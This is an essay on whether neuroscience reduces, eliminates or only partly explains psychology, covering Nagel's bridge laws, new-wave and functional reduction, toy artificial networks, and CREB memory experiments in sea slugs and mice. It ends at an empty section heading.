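# Reduction, Elimination or Limited Explanation: How Neuroscience Relates to Psychology, and What Follows for Explaining a System by Its Internals

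## Psychological and neural theories of the same system

Psychology and neuroscience both offer theories of why people and animals behave as they do. Psychologists explain behaviour by states such as beliefs, memories, attention and goals, while neuroscientists explain it by nerve cells and the signals that pass through the connections between them. Since both are theories of the same organism, philosophers have long argued about whether neuroscience will absorb psychology, replace it, or explain only part of what it covers. The dispute began over brains but now extends to artificial neural networks, computer systems whose behaviour people readily describe in psychological terms and whose internal workings researchers can inspect.

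If a woman sees dark clouds through the window and takes an umbrella on her way out, the ordinary explanation is that she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. McGinn's *Belief, Desire, and Action* includes taking an umbrella among the everyday cases that seem to call for this analysis, which joins a desire to a belief about how to satisfy it. Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) states the rule behind such explanations. If someone desires that *p*, believes that *p* will come about if *q* does, and is able to bring *q* about, then that person brings *q* about, unless they have conflicting desires or a better strategy. If *p* is "I stay dry" and *q* is "I carry an umbrella", the woman's behaviour follows from the rule.

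The other explanation describes her nervous system. Light from the window changes the activity of cells in her retinas, which change the activity of cells in the visual parts of her brain, and after many more steps neurons in her spinal cord make her arm muscles contract. Nobody can yet fill in all the steps, but a complete account would trace every step from the light to the arm's movement without needing the words "rain" or "want". Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, asks why we shouldn't always prefer the chemical explanation if it draws on wider and deeper principles.

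### Folk psychology and scientific psychology

The umbrella explanation belongs to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and other attitudes. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as the belief, hope or fear that it will rain. Churchland counts folk psychology as a theory because its rules have the same form as laws of physics. A physical law can relate a body's mass, the force on it and its acceleration through their numerical values, and the umbrella rule similarly relates a belief, a desire and an action through the propositions involved. If folk psychology is a theory, it could turn out to be false, as other common-sense theories have.

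Much of scientific psychology concerns things ordinary people have no opinion about. It typically produces cognitive models. Weiskopf, in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, describes a cognitive model as a specification of a mental capacity, the representations, processes and resources behind it, and how these work together. For instance, psychologists have two models of how people sort things into categories. In one, a person compares a new animal with a stored summary of the typical bird, and in the other, with stored memories of particular birds. Both fit the behavioural data about equally well. Weiskopf reports that Mack, Preston and Love compared the models with brain scans taken during such tasks, and that many participants seemed to rely on particular memories, while a substantial minority used summaries or a mixture. The neural evidence helped researchers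 choose between two psychological theories without giving up psychological theory.

The border between folk and scientific psychology is disputed because scientists also speak of beliefs and intentions. The comparative psychologist Derek Penn holds that such words remain folk psychology, whoever uses them, until someone restates them in computational or neural terms. Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, disagrees and cites the Theory of Planned Behaviour. This social psychology model, which has a good record of prediction, combines beliefs and intentions with social norms and people's sense of how much control they have. He argues that "time" and "space" also began as everyday words, yet nobody calls modern physics folk physics. This seems a good reason to think that scientists can use these words without doing folk psychology, but it leaves open whether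 the refined notion of belief picks out anything in the brain.

The distinction matters because a position can be true of one psychology and false of the other. Churchland's attack on propositional attitudes could succeed without undermining most memory research. Conversely, folk psychology could survive changes to the scientific categories. In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst describes how the categories that guide brain imaging fail to match individual brain regions. For example, one patch of the fusiform area responds when people read words, classify animals, or process visual or tactile information generally. Neuroscientists may well redraw their categories as a result. Dewhurst thinks this could leave folk psychology intact, since on his view people use it to interpret and predict what whole persons do, and make no claim about the mechanisms inside them.

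### Levels of description

Writers on this subject use "level" in at least two senses. One concerns parts and wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists atoms, molecules, cells, tissues, organs and organisms, each composed of things from the level below. McCauley, in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, notes that nearly everyone in the debate stacks the sciences in a similar way, with psychology above neuroscience and below the social sciences.

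"Level" can also mean a way of describing the same thing in more or less detail. A pocket calculator, for example, can be described as adding numbers, as following a procedure such as adding digits from the right and carrying, or as circuits that carry out that procedure. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of this kind for the brain: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. The procedure is not a larger thing with the circuits as its parts. Likewise, although a neuron is part of the woman with the umbrella, a pattern of firing in her brain may be the same thing as her expectation of rain, described in other words.

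Philosophers disagree about how independent such descriptions are. We can know that a device adds without knowing which procedure it uses, but its hardware rules some procedures out, for example by limiting how precisely it can represent a quantity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation object to a strict separation of levels for this sort of reason. Mechanistic explanation shows how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon, and these philosophers treat levels as simplified descriptions within a single model of the mechanism.

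### Being physical and being explained by neuroscience

The claim that minds are physical is different from the claim that neuroscience will explain them, though people often confuse the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicalists allow that psychological or social things may not look physical, but insist that they are physical or supervene on the physical. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. Supervenience does not settle which science will explain what. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, Donald Davidson accepted supervenience but denied that any laws connect the mental with the physical.

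Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made the same distinction with an example from economics. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if one category in physics covered all of these. Similarly, every psychological event could be a neural event without psychology's categories matching those of neuroscience. Fodor thought that many physiological psychologists were committed to reduction only because they had mistaken it for physicalism.

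Gold and Stoljar (1999), in *A neuron doctrine in the philosophy of neuroscience*, attribute that mistake to Paul and Patricia Churchland, the best-known philosophical advocates of neuroscience. The Churchlands had written that because psychological phenomena arise from biological organisation, we expect to understand them in terms of it. Gold and Stoljar reply that this does not follow, since an earthquake consists of the movements of countless particles, yet no sensible explanation of it mentions them. The reply is logically correct, but the Churchlands spoke of a presumption in favour of reduction or elimination, which is weaker than a proof. Gold and Stoljar also allow that what the brain is made of may give some reason to expect neurobiology to play a part in the final theory.

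The dispute is partly about what "neuroscience" means. If it means cognitive neuroscience, which already includes psychology, then hardly anyone denies that neuroscience will explain whatever science can explain about the mind, and the claim does not threaten psychology. The claim becomes radical if "neuroscience" means only the anatomy, physiology and chemistry of the nervous system. Linguists, for example, explain the ability to speak by largely unconscious knowledge of grammatical rules, and on the radical claim their theories must either translate into neural terms or serve as stopgaps. *The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine*, a reply to Gold and Stoljar, objects that the choice between these two readings leaves no interesting place for views on which psychology and neurobiology are integrated without either absorbing the other. The objection is fair, since much actual research seems to integrate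 them in this way.

### Reduction, elimination and limited explanation

All three positions accept that minds are physical. They disagree about what will become of psychological theory as neuroscience improves.

According to reduction, psychological theory is at least roughly true, and neuroscience can fully explain why. On this view, the woman did believe that it would rain, and her belief consisted in some state of her brain. Weiskopf says that a successful reduction must preserve the things psychologists talk about and must not lose much explanatory power in moving to the neural theory. The classical method is to derive psychological laws from neural ones using bridge laws, which are statements that link the terms of the two theories.

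Eliminativists expect all or a large part of psychological theory to prove so mistaken that the things it describes will have no place in a better theory. Their usual target is folk psychology. If they are right, beliefs do not exist, and whatever in the woman's brain made her take the umbrella was not a belief about rain.

Limited explanation is the view that neuroscience explains some psychological phenomena, or some aspects of them, and that psychological theory is needed to explain the rest. "Limited" has several meanings, and an argument for one kind of limit may not support another.

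A person can hold different positions about different parts of psychology, such as reductionism about short-term memory and eliminativism about the will. The positions are also partly forecasts. Churchland described the main views on mind and body as anticipations of what future research will reveal about folk psychology, so evidence could eventually count against any of them.

### From smooth reduction to outright replacement

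Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, place reduction and elimination at two ends of one scale, drawing on older episodes in science whose outcome is known.

Near the smooth end is temperature. Treat a gas in a container as *n* molecules, each of mass *m* and with typical speed *v*, that obey Newton's laws and bounce off the walls. One can then derive that pressure times volume is

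PV = (2n/3) × (mv²/2).

Physicists already knew the gas law PV = μRT, in which μ is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature. The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal, and

T = (2n/3μR) × (mv²/2).

Since n/μ is the fixed number of molecules in a mole, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of a molecule, mv²/2. The equations matched in form, and molecular energy also turned out to have the causal properties that the older theory had given to temperature. Physicists concluded that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, which explained what temperature is without denying that it is real.

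Einstein's special theory of relativity and Newton's mechanics fall somewhere in the middle. For bodies that move much more slowly than light, Einstein's theory yields laws that no experiment could distinguish from Newton's. But Newton treated mass and length as properties a body has in itself, while in relativity a body has them only relative to a frame of reference. Newton's theory is still useful, and physicists can explain why it worked so well, though some of what it implied about the world was false.

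Phlogiston is at the far end. Chemists once believed that burning objects give off this substance, but Antoine Lavoisier showed that they take up oxygen instead. Nothing in the new chemistry resembled phlogiston closely enough to be identified with it, and chemists stopped believing in it.

In *Mind-Brain Reduction*, Patricia Churchland (1982) observed that a new theory more often substantially changes the old one than absorbs it as largely correct. Paul Churchland wrote that reduction may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between" (quoted in *Collapse of the New Wave*). So there may be no sharp point at which revision ends and elimination begins. Suppose neuroscientists found states that guide action much as beliefs should, but that come in degrees and correspond to no particular sentence. One philosopher might say that they had discovered what beliefs are, and another that they had discovered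 there are none, though the two could agree on every fact about the brain. The Churchlands saw "conflicting indications" for psychology as a whole, and suggested only that notions such as belief and the will would perhaps disappear.

Hochstein (2015), in *Giving up on convergence and autonomy*, treats reduction and elimination as two possible results of one expected process, in which psychology and neuroscience converge on a single account of behaviour. Limited explanation does not fit easily into this picture, because its defenders expect part of psychology to stay outside the neural theory and still be true. The Churchlands do mention theories that resisted reduction. From 1864 to 1905, physicists widely expected to reduce electromagnetism to the mechanics of an all-pervading aether, but relativity ruled out the aether, and electromagnetism remained as a fundamental theory. The reduction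 of the theory of stars failed only until physicists discovered the energy in the atomic nucleus, since mechanical and chemical energy could have kept a star shining for a few tens of millions of years at most, which was far too short. A psychological phenomenon that today's neuroscience cannot explain might resemble either case, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

McCauley objects that the scale mixes different relations between theories, and he thinks the pattern of scientific revolutions fits psychology and neuroscience worst. Phlogiston and oxygen were rival answers to the same question at the same level, so chemists had to choose between them. A theory of memory and a theory of synapses need not compete like this. The objection is weaker against someone like Paul Churchland, who takes folk psychology to be a theory of the inner causes of behaviour, because folk psychology and neuroscience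 then give competing accounts of the same events.

### Artificial networks as test cases

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and converts the total into a signal of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* describes this basic operation, which modellers also use for biological neurons.

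A toy network that recommends whether to carry an umbrella has two inputs, the darkness of the sky (1.0) and the forecast chance of rain (0.5). Unit A has weights 0.6 and 0.8, so its weighted sum is 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. Unit B has weights −1.0 and 0.4, which gives −0.8. Under a common rule, a unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so A has an activity of 1.0 and B has 0. The list (1.0, 0) is the activation vector of these two units for these inputs. A final unit has weights of 2 on A and −1 on B, so its weighted sum is 2.0. If the designer has set its threshold at 1, the output is "take the umbrella". Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the network's outputs. Large language models repeat steps like these with billions of weights.

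Philosophers distinguish a state's content, which is what the state is about or represents as being so, from its vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries the content. If the vector (1.0, 0) represents rain as likely, the content is that rain is likely, and the vehicle is the pair of numbers.

Networks make good test cases because anyone who has the weights can read and change every value. In the toy network, a researcher can set A to zero and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. The final unit then receives 0, and the recommendation disappears. No neuroscientist can record every neuron in the woman's brain, let alone reset one and replay the same morning. When a neural explanation of her behaviour falls short, a reductionist can always answer that the measurements are incomplete. But if researchers who have every value in a network still need psychological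 terms to explain what it does, incomplete measurement cannot be the reason. Network units are much simpler than neurons, though. They represent firing rates and the strength of synapses but omit most of a cell's chemistry, so a result about networks applies to brains only where those omissions make no difference.

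## Reduction by deriving psychological laws from neural ones

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known statement of the classical method of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his account, a theory reduces to a more basic one when its laws follow logically from the laws of the more basic theory together with bridge laws. If psychology reduces to neuroscience in this sense, anyone who accepts the neural theory and the bridge laws must accept the psychological laws too.

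Bridge laws matter because of a simple point about logic. Trivial exceptions aside, no term can appear in the conclusion of a valid deduction unless it also appears in the premises. The word "temperature" occurs nowhere in the laws of mechanics, and "belief" occurs nowhere in the physiology of nerve cells. Nagel therefore set two conditions. Connectability requires a bridge law for each missing term. Derivability requires that the higher laws then follow. As McCauley spells out, the premises must also include boundary conditions, which state the circumstances in which the bridge laws hold. The whole pattern is

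laws of the lower theory + bridge laws + boundary conditions ⟹ laws of the higher theory.

### The gas law worked through

Nagel's main example was also the gas law. Its derivation from mechanics follows the simplified version in *The Material Mind*, a book on the prospects for reducing psychology to neuroscience.

A box of volume V holds N molecules, each of mass m. The boundary conditions are that the molecules are tiny compared with the distances between them, that they bounce off the walls without losing energy, and that the gas is in equilibrium, so its averages stay steady. For simplicity, we assume that every molecule moves at the same speed v and that a sixth of them are heading towards each wall.

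In a short time t, a molecule heading for the wall will reach it if it starts within a distance vt. For a patch of wall with area A, the molecules close enough occupy a volume Avt. There are N/V molecules in each unit of volume, so the number of hits is (1/6)(N/V)Avt. Each molecule arrives with momentum mv and leaves with the same momentum in the opposite direction, a change of 2mv. Force is the change of momentum per unit of time, so the force on the patch is (1/3)(N/V)Amv². Dividing by the area gives the pressure:

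P = (1/3)(N/V)mv².

Writing ⟨E⟩ for the average of the kinetic energy mv²/2, which also covers the realistic case of molecules with different speeds, we get

PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

So far this is mechanics plus some averaging, and temperature has not come up. The gas law PV = μRT can also be written PV = NkT, which counts molecules instead of moles and uses Boltzmann's constant k, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The bridge law is

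⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT.

Substituting ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT into the mechanical result, PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, gives the gas law, PV = NkT. At 300 K, roughly the temperature of a warm room, ⟨E⟩ is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at a little over 500 metres per second.

A bridge law gains support from whatever it helps to explain beyond the law it was introduced to derive. Nagel accepted that the bridge law used to derive the gas law would be arbitrary if it helped to derive nothing else. But if we assume that molecules have some size and attract one another, the same theory yields van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better. The theory also ties the constant in the gas law to the number of molecules in a given volume of gas, and physicists get nearly the same number from heat, from the jiggling of small particles in a fluid and from the structure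 of crystals. By this standard, one correlation between a brain state and a mental state is not yet much of a reduction.

### What a psychological derivation would need

To derive the umbrella rule for the desire to stay dry and the belief that an umbrella will help, we would need a neural law, for instance that a brain in states B and D together goes into state M. We would also need bridge laws under which a person has the belief exactly when her brain is in B, has the desire exactly when it is in D, and sets about taking the umbrella exactly when it is in M. The boundary conditions would be that she is awake and that nothing else in her brain interferes.

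That covers only one belief and one desire, but the general rule covers all of them. People can believe indefinitely many things, so a list of bridge laws would never be finished. The gas case avoids this problem because a single equation assigns a temperature to every value of the average energy. Psychology would likewise need a general bridge law that takes us from brain states to the propositions people believe, and nobody has one. The clause about conflicting desires needs a bridge law too, since "desire" is one of the missing terms.

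The bridge law also needs the words "exactly when". If we knew only that state B is enough for having the belief, a person might have the belief through some other brain state, and the neural law about B would not apply to her. Nagel allowed in a footnote that bridge laws might run in one direction only, and some reductionists cite this to justify doing without two-way links. Endicott points out in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* that they leave out what Nagel said next, which is that with one-way links the higher science will not in general be deducible. Endicott is right about both the text and the logic. This makes multiple realizability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same mental state, a serious threat to Nagel's model.

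### Bridge laws as identities

It is not obvious what kind of statement a bridge law is. On an older model of reduction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Rudolf Carnap, we reduce one thing to others by transforming every statement about it into statements about them. But people who say that milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules, which many of them have never heard of. Nagel concluded that "temperature" does not mean "average molecular energy". He thought a bridge law could be a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how physicists set out the theory.

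The identity theorists of the 1950s held that consciousness is in fact a brain process, and doesn't merely correlate with one. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place compared this to lightning being a motion of electric charges. He granted that we can describe our sensations while knowing nothing about brains, and that we can say without contradiction that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. These facts show that the words differ in meaning, but not that they refer to different things, and the same is true of "lightning" and "motion of electric charges". According to Place, we can identify consciousness with a pattern of brain activity if that activity explains what people report when they observe their own experience.

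J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1959, largely on grounds of simplicity. He thought that if physics and chemistry can account for everything else about organisms, it would be odd for sensations alone to be something extra, connected to brain processes by laws of their own. Identifying pain with a brain process also removes the question of why the two occur together, which a mere correlation leaves open.

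These arguments describe what a successful bridge law would achieve, but they don't supply one. The usual example was that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, but C-fibres turned out to be involved in only one aspect of how pain signals travel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early identity theorists admitted that their neural terms were placeholders for whatever later neuroscience might find.

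### The programme of unified science

Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), aimed more broadly to reduce every science, step by step, to the physics of elementary particles. They arranged the objects of science in six levels, from elementary particles up to social groups, and proposed to explain each higher level by a theory about its parts one level down. They called it "fantastic" to expect atomic physics to explain a psychological regularity directly. But if a theory of neurons explains psychology, biochemistry explains neurons, and atomic physics explains biochemistry, then psychology reduces to atomic physics through these steps.

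They offered this as a working hypothesis and gave several reasons for it. Scientists had already carried out such reductions at several levels, and the newly discovered structure of DNA was beginning to explain heredity. Cells existed before multicellular animals, so it is natural to look for an explanation of the animal in its cells. The alternatives, such as vital forces and immaterial minds, had led to no testable predictions.

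Oppenheim and Putnam had less evidence to cite for psychology. Their clearest case was the Weber–Fechner law, according to which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus's strength, so each doubling of the stimulus strengthens the sensation by the same amount. They said Hudson Hoagland's work had already reduced this law. They also cited Donald Hebb's theory of the brain and the networks of idealised neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed to perform logical operations. Those designs were evidence about what neurons could do, and Oppenheim and Putnam left it to physiologists to find out whether brains contain anything like them.

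Their definition of reduction was also weaker than Nagel's. The lower theory has to explain all the observations that the higher theory explained, at least as systematically, but it need not yield the higher theory's laws. A neural theory could meet this standard by predicting that the woman's hand will close on the umbrella, without implying anything about beliefs. Phlogiston theory likewise reduces to oxygen chemistry, which explains what phlogiston was supposed to explain, even though phlogiston does not exist. The programme could therefore succeed without settling whether beliefs exist.

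### Deriving a theory that is false

Nagel's stricter requirement has a difficulty of its own. True premises cannot entail a false conclusion, yet many of the theories that scientists are said to have reduced are, strictly speaking, false. Johannes Kepler held that if you divide the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, a, by the square of the time t that it takes to go round, you get the same number for every planet:

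a³/t² = constant.

As *The Material Mind* explains, Newton's theory gives a different result. For a planet of mass m going round a Sun of mass M, with nothing else pulling on either, it is

a³/t² = c(M + m),

where c is a constant. The right-hand side changes from planet to planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its number is about a tenth of one per cent larger than that of a planet with hardly any mass. Kepler's law is an excellent approximation, but it does not follow from Newton's laws.

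One remedy is to add a false premise, such as that the planets have no mass. Kepler's law then follows, and we know which premise causes the error. This does not help when the older theory's terms refer to nothing. If relativity is right that no object has mass in Newton's sense, then a bridge law equating Newtonian mass with something in relativity is false too. McCauley reports William Wimsatt's remark that if a false theory seems to follow from a true one, the deduction must contain an equivocation.

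Psychology probably has the same problem. The umbrella rule is at best roughly true, so a good neural theory will probably contradict it in some cases.

### Corrected theories and equipotent images

In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed that the lower theory entails a corrected version of the higher theory, which closely resembles the original. Endicott reports that Schaffner's example was the gene. Until the late 1950s biologists defined a gene as the smallest piece of a chromosome that can mutate, as the smallest piece that can be exchanged with a matching chromosome, and as the piece responsible for one trait. These turned out to be different things, and only the third has roughly the role of Mendel's gene. Molecular biology therefore yields a revised version of Mendel's genetics. Schaffner kept the bridge laws, which now connect the lower theory with the corrected one.

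Clifford Hooker and the Churchlands went further with what philosophers call new-wave reduction, in which the deduction takes place entirely in the vocabulary of the lower theory. The result is what Paul Churchland called an "equipotent image" of the old theory. It is an image because it has much the same structure, and equipotent because it can explain and predict at least as much. In the gas case, PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ is an image of PV = NkT, with (2/3)⟨E⟩ in the place of kT. This close match puts the case near the smooth end of the Churchlands' scale, while a poor match puts a theory near the phlogiston end.

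This accommodates false theories, because nobody has to deduce them. But whether an old theory counts as reduced then depends on how close the resemblance is, and neither Schaffner nor Hooker could say exactly how close it must be. Churchland (1982) thought a formal test was unlikely. She listed the confusion that keeping an old word would cause, and the opportunities for publicity and grants, among the things that influence whether scientists say they have kept an old concept or replaced it. She did not think this mattered much, so long as the new theory is better, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether there are beliefs.

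John Bickle tried to make the account more exact. He wrote out the gas derivation using only the number, masses and velocities of the molecules and the dimensions of the box. He also developed a mathematical way to measure how much a reduction corrects the older theory. He argued that reduction needs no bridge laws, so it could succeed even if Davidson was right that no laws connect the mental with the physical.

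*The Material Mind* disputes this even for gases. A single molecule has no temperature, and a gas has one only in equilibrium, when its averages hold steady. The standard way to connect the two descriptions is to imagine many gases with the same volume and other large-scale features, and to assign probabilities to them. Newton's laws do not supply those probabilities. A new-wave reductionist could count statistics as part of the lower theory, since the averages are still averages of molecular quantities. That seems reasonable for gases, but it expands the lower theory to make the reduction possible.

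A simpler worry is that a lower theory has endlessly many consequences, and nothing in it marks any of them as the image of a higher theory. Physicists picked out PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ because they already had the gas law to compare it with. Endicott similarly doubts that the image must use only the lower theory's vocabulary, since corrected theories often borrow concepts from both the higher and the lower theory. And when the match is close enough to justify an identity, the statement of that identity is still a bridge law, though it is now a conclusion rather than a premise.

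### Kim's functional reduction

Jaegwon Kim proposed a method, functional reduction, for getting bridge laws that need no further explanation. It has three steps. The first step is to define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury causes and that makes an animal wince and protect the injured part. The second step is to find what fills that role in the animal in question. The third step is to explain how it does so, for instance by tracing the path from damaged tissue through the nervous system to the muscles.

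If all three steps succeed, they explain why this neural state goes with pain. Pain is by definition whatever does this job, and this state does it. Different neural states can do the job in different species, so each reduction may hold for only one kind of creature. Kim called such reductions "local".

The first step is the hard one because a belief has no typical effect by itself. Believing that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and it makes someone who enjoys the rain leave the umbrella at home. We therefore have to define beliefs and desires together, by all their relations, and a mistake about those relations could mean that no states fit the definitions. Kim thought that beliefs and desires could be defined by what they do, but that the felt quality of an experience such as pain could not. On his view, functional reduction would therefore cover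 much of psychology but not all of it.

### What complete knowledge of the internals would give us

If a derivation of this kind exists, complete knowledge of a system's internals is enough in principle to recover its psychology, provided that we also have statements linking the two. Nagel showed why the links matter using an example from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle, and all the forces between them, and could therefore predict everything. Nagel replied that it could not logically deduce a statement about temperature, because the word is not in its premises. Similarly, someone who has all the weights of an artificial network can calculate every activation and output, but she cannot deduce that a particular vector represents rain as likely without a statement connecting vectors with what they represent. Kim's method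 would let her work out that connection if she first had a definition of the state of representing rain as likely.

Nagel added that if physiologists discovered exactly which conditions produce headaches, they would have explained headaches and would not have shown them to be illusory.

Saying that psychological laws can be derived from neural ones "in principle" leaves several practical questions open. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it hopelessly impractical to derive one person's behaviour from her elementary particles, even if every reduction in the chain held. Nagel noted that even if biology reduced to quantum mechanics, the theory of the gene might remain the better tool for studying inheritance. He also insisted that a claim of reducibility must specify the date of the theories involved. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but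 not to the mechanics of 1700, so a failure to derive psychology from today's neuroscience would not rule out deriving it from a later one. Even if a derivation is possible in principle, researchers still have to find the bridge laws. Physicists could connect temperature with molecular energy because they had thermometers and an accurate gas law before they had the molecular theory, and neuroscientists need reasonably accurate psychological laws to find the corresponding links.

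## Reduction by experiment: the case of memory

Neuroscientists who study memory change a molecule in an animal's nerve cells and see whether the animal still remembers. They seldom try to derive psychological laws. John Bickle, who had earlier tried to make new-wave reduction more exact, came to regard experiments like these as the real form of reduction in neuroscience. His "ruthless" reductionism links the mind directly to molecules. If changing a molecule in a living animal changes how well the animal does on a memory test, and the other evidence fits, then on his view the molecular pathway explains the memory, without any need for a bridge law or a derivation.

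Bickle and the neurobiologist Alcino Silva ask for four kinds of evidence before they accept such an explanation:

1. The activity of the molecule correlates strongly with the behaviour.
2. Reducing that activity impairs the behaviour.
3. Increasing it strengthens the behaviour or brings it about.
4. Other findings, such as what biologists already know about the molecule, make the link plausible.

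A correlation alone might mean only that the molecule responds to learning, so most of the weight falls on the two interventions.

This is still meant as an account of reduction. Bickle and Theurer (2013) say that a reduction should explain more than the older theory did and organise it better, which is close to the standard Oppenheim and Putnam used. Bickle and Theurer's example is the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread their study over time. They explain it by the interaction between a protein that switches genes on and an enzyme that inhibits the protein.

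### Sensitization in a sea slug

When something touches the siphon of the sea slug *Aplysia*, the animal pulls in its gill. After a shock to the tail, it reacts more strongly to the same touch, which psychologists call sensitization. *Aplysia* suits research on memory because, as *Molecular Determinants of the Spacing Effect* explains, its neurons are few, large and easy to identify. Its central nervous system has about 20,000 of them. Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, describes how his laboratory and others traced sensitization to particular molecules. A single training trial leaves a memory that lasts minutes, while repeated, spaced trials leave one that lasts days or weeks.

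The short-lived memory begins when the shock makes certain neurons release serotonin onto the sensory neurons that respond to the touch. Serotonin raises the level of a small molecule, cAMP, inside the sensory neuron. The cAMP frees the active part of an enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA), which alters proteins at the synapse, the junction with the next cell. The sensory neuron then releases more transmitter onto the motor neurons that move the gill. Researchers checked this chain by starting it partway along. Injecting cAMP into a sensory neuron made the neuron release more transmitter for a while, and injecting the active part of PKA also increased the release.

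To study the long-lasting form, researchers grew sensory and motor neurons together in a dish and applied serotonin in place of the shocks. One brief application strengthened the synapse for minutes, and repeated, spaced applications strengthened it for more than a week. Lee, Bailey and colleagues (2008) explain in *Transcriptional regulation of long-term memory in the marine snail Aplysia* that short-term memory needs only changes to proteins the cell already has, but long-term memory needs the cell to switch on genes and make new proteins. Repeated serotonin sends PKA into the cell nucleus, where it activates CREB, a protein that switches on these genes.

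In 1990 Pramod Dash and others in Kandel's laboratory injected sensory neurons with short pieces of DNA that bound CREB and kept it from binding to the cell's own genes. This blocked the long-term strengthening and left the short-term strengthening intact. When other researchers removed CREB-2, a related protein that restrains long-term strengthening, a single application of serotonin strengthened the synapse for days. Injecting activated CREB was enough by itself to strengthen the synapse for 24 hours.

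These experiments meet the two intervention criteria very well, but they intervene on the strength of a synapse. Cells in a dish cannot show gill withdrawal, so the connection with memory depends on experiments with whole animals.

### Mice with a disrupted CREB gene

Silva's laboratory investigated the question in mammals, using mice that lacked two forms of CREB. Günther Schütz, a molecular biologist who studied CREB in the liver, had bred them. In *Deficient long-term memory in mice with a targeted mutation*, Bourtchuladze, Frenguelli and colleagues (1994) tested the mice on two tasks. In fear conditioning, a mouse receives a shock in a particular chamber or after a tone, and if it remembers, it freezes when it encounters the chamber or tone again. In the water maze, it has to learn where a platform is hidden in a pool. The mutants' memory was normal 30 to 60 minutes after training, but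 their long-term memory was severely impaired.

The same team studied slices of the hippocampus, a brain region that mice need for remembering places. A burst of electrical stimulation there produces long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses. In slices from the mutants, the increase was gone 90 minutes after the burst.

The mice's normal short-term memory shows that they could feel the shock and swim properly, because otherwise they would have failed the early tests as well. But every cell in these mice had lacked the two forms of CREB since before birth, so their brains might have developed abnormally in ways that affect only lasting memories.

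A more selective experiment reduces this worry. In *Genetic demonstration of a role for PKA* (1997), Ted Abel and others in Kandel's laboratory gave mice a gene that inhibits PKA, one of the enzymes that lead to the activation of CREB, and confined its effect to the hippocampus and other parts of the forebrain. Bickle (2021) describes the behavioural results in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*. The mice learned to fear both a chamber and a tone. Their long-term memory of the chamber, which depends on the hippocampus, was poor, but they remembered the tone as well as normal mice did. Memory of the tone depends on the amygdala, where Abel's team thought the added gene was probably less active. A general defect in forming lasting memories would have impaired memory of the tone too.

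### Switching off one memory

Sheena Josselyn, Jin-Hee Han and others then asked whether CREB affects which neurons take part in a particular memory. They used a virus to raise the level of CREB in about 15 per cent of the neurons in part of the mouse amygdala, and taught the mice to fear a tone. Earlier recordings had shown that this kind of training activates about 25 per cent of the neurons there. The group of neurons whose activity underlies a memory is called its memory trace. If CREB made no difference to which neurons joined the trace, just under 4 per cent of all the neurons there (0.15 × 0.25) should both have extra CREB and belong to the trace.

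To find the trace, the researchers looked for a type of RNA that appears in a neuron's nucleus soon after the neuron has been highly active. After the mice had recalled the tone, neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as untreated neurons to contain this RNA. Neurons with a defective form of CREB were a twelfth as likely. So the researchers could influence which neurons became part of a memory.

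This allowed researchers to disrupt a memory. Yu Zhou and others in Silva's laboratory gave neurons both extra CREB and a fruit fly gene for a receptor that quiets the neuron when a certain peptide is present. Giving the mice the peptide after training weakened their recall of the tone. In tests without the peptide, the memory was still there or had returned. Han and others in Josselyn's laboratory killed the neurons with extra CREB after training. Those mice lost the fear permanently, while killing a similar number of neurons at random had no effect on it.

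The comparison with random neurons makes it hard to blame the loss on general damage to the amygdala. Bickle says the permanence of the loss suggests that the memory was erased. That may be right, but the mice would also have lost the fear permanently if the memory was stored elsewhere and these neurons were needed only to retrieve it, since dead neurons can't do that.

### From intervention to explanation

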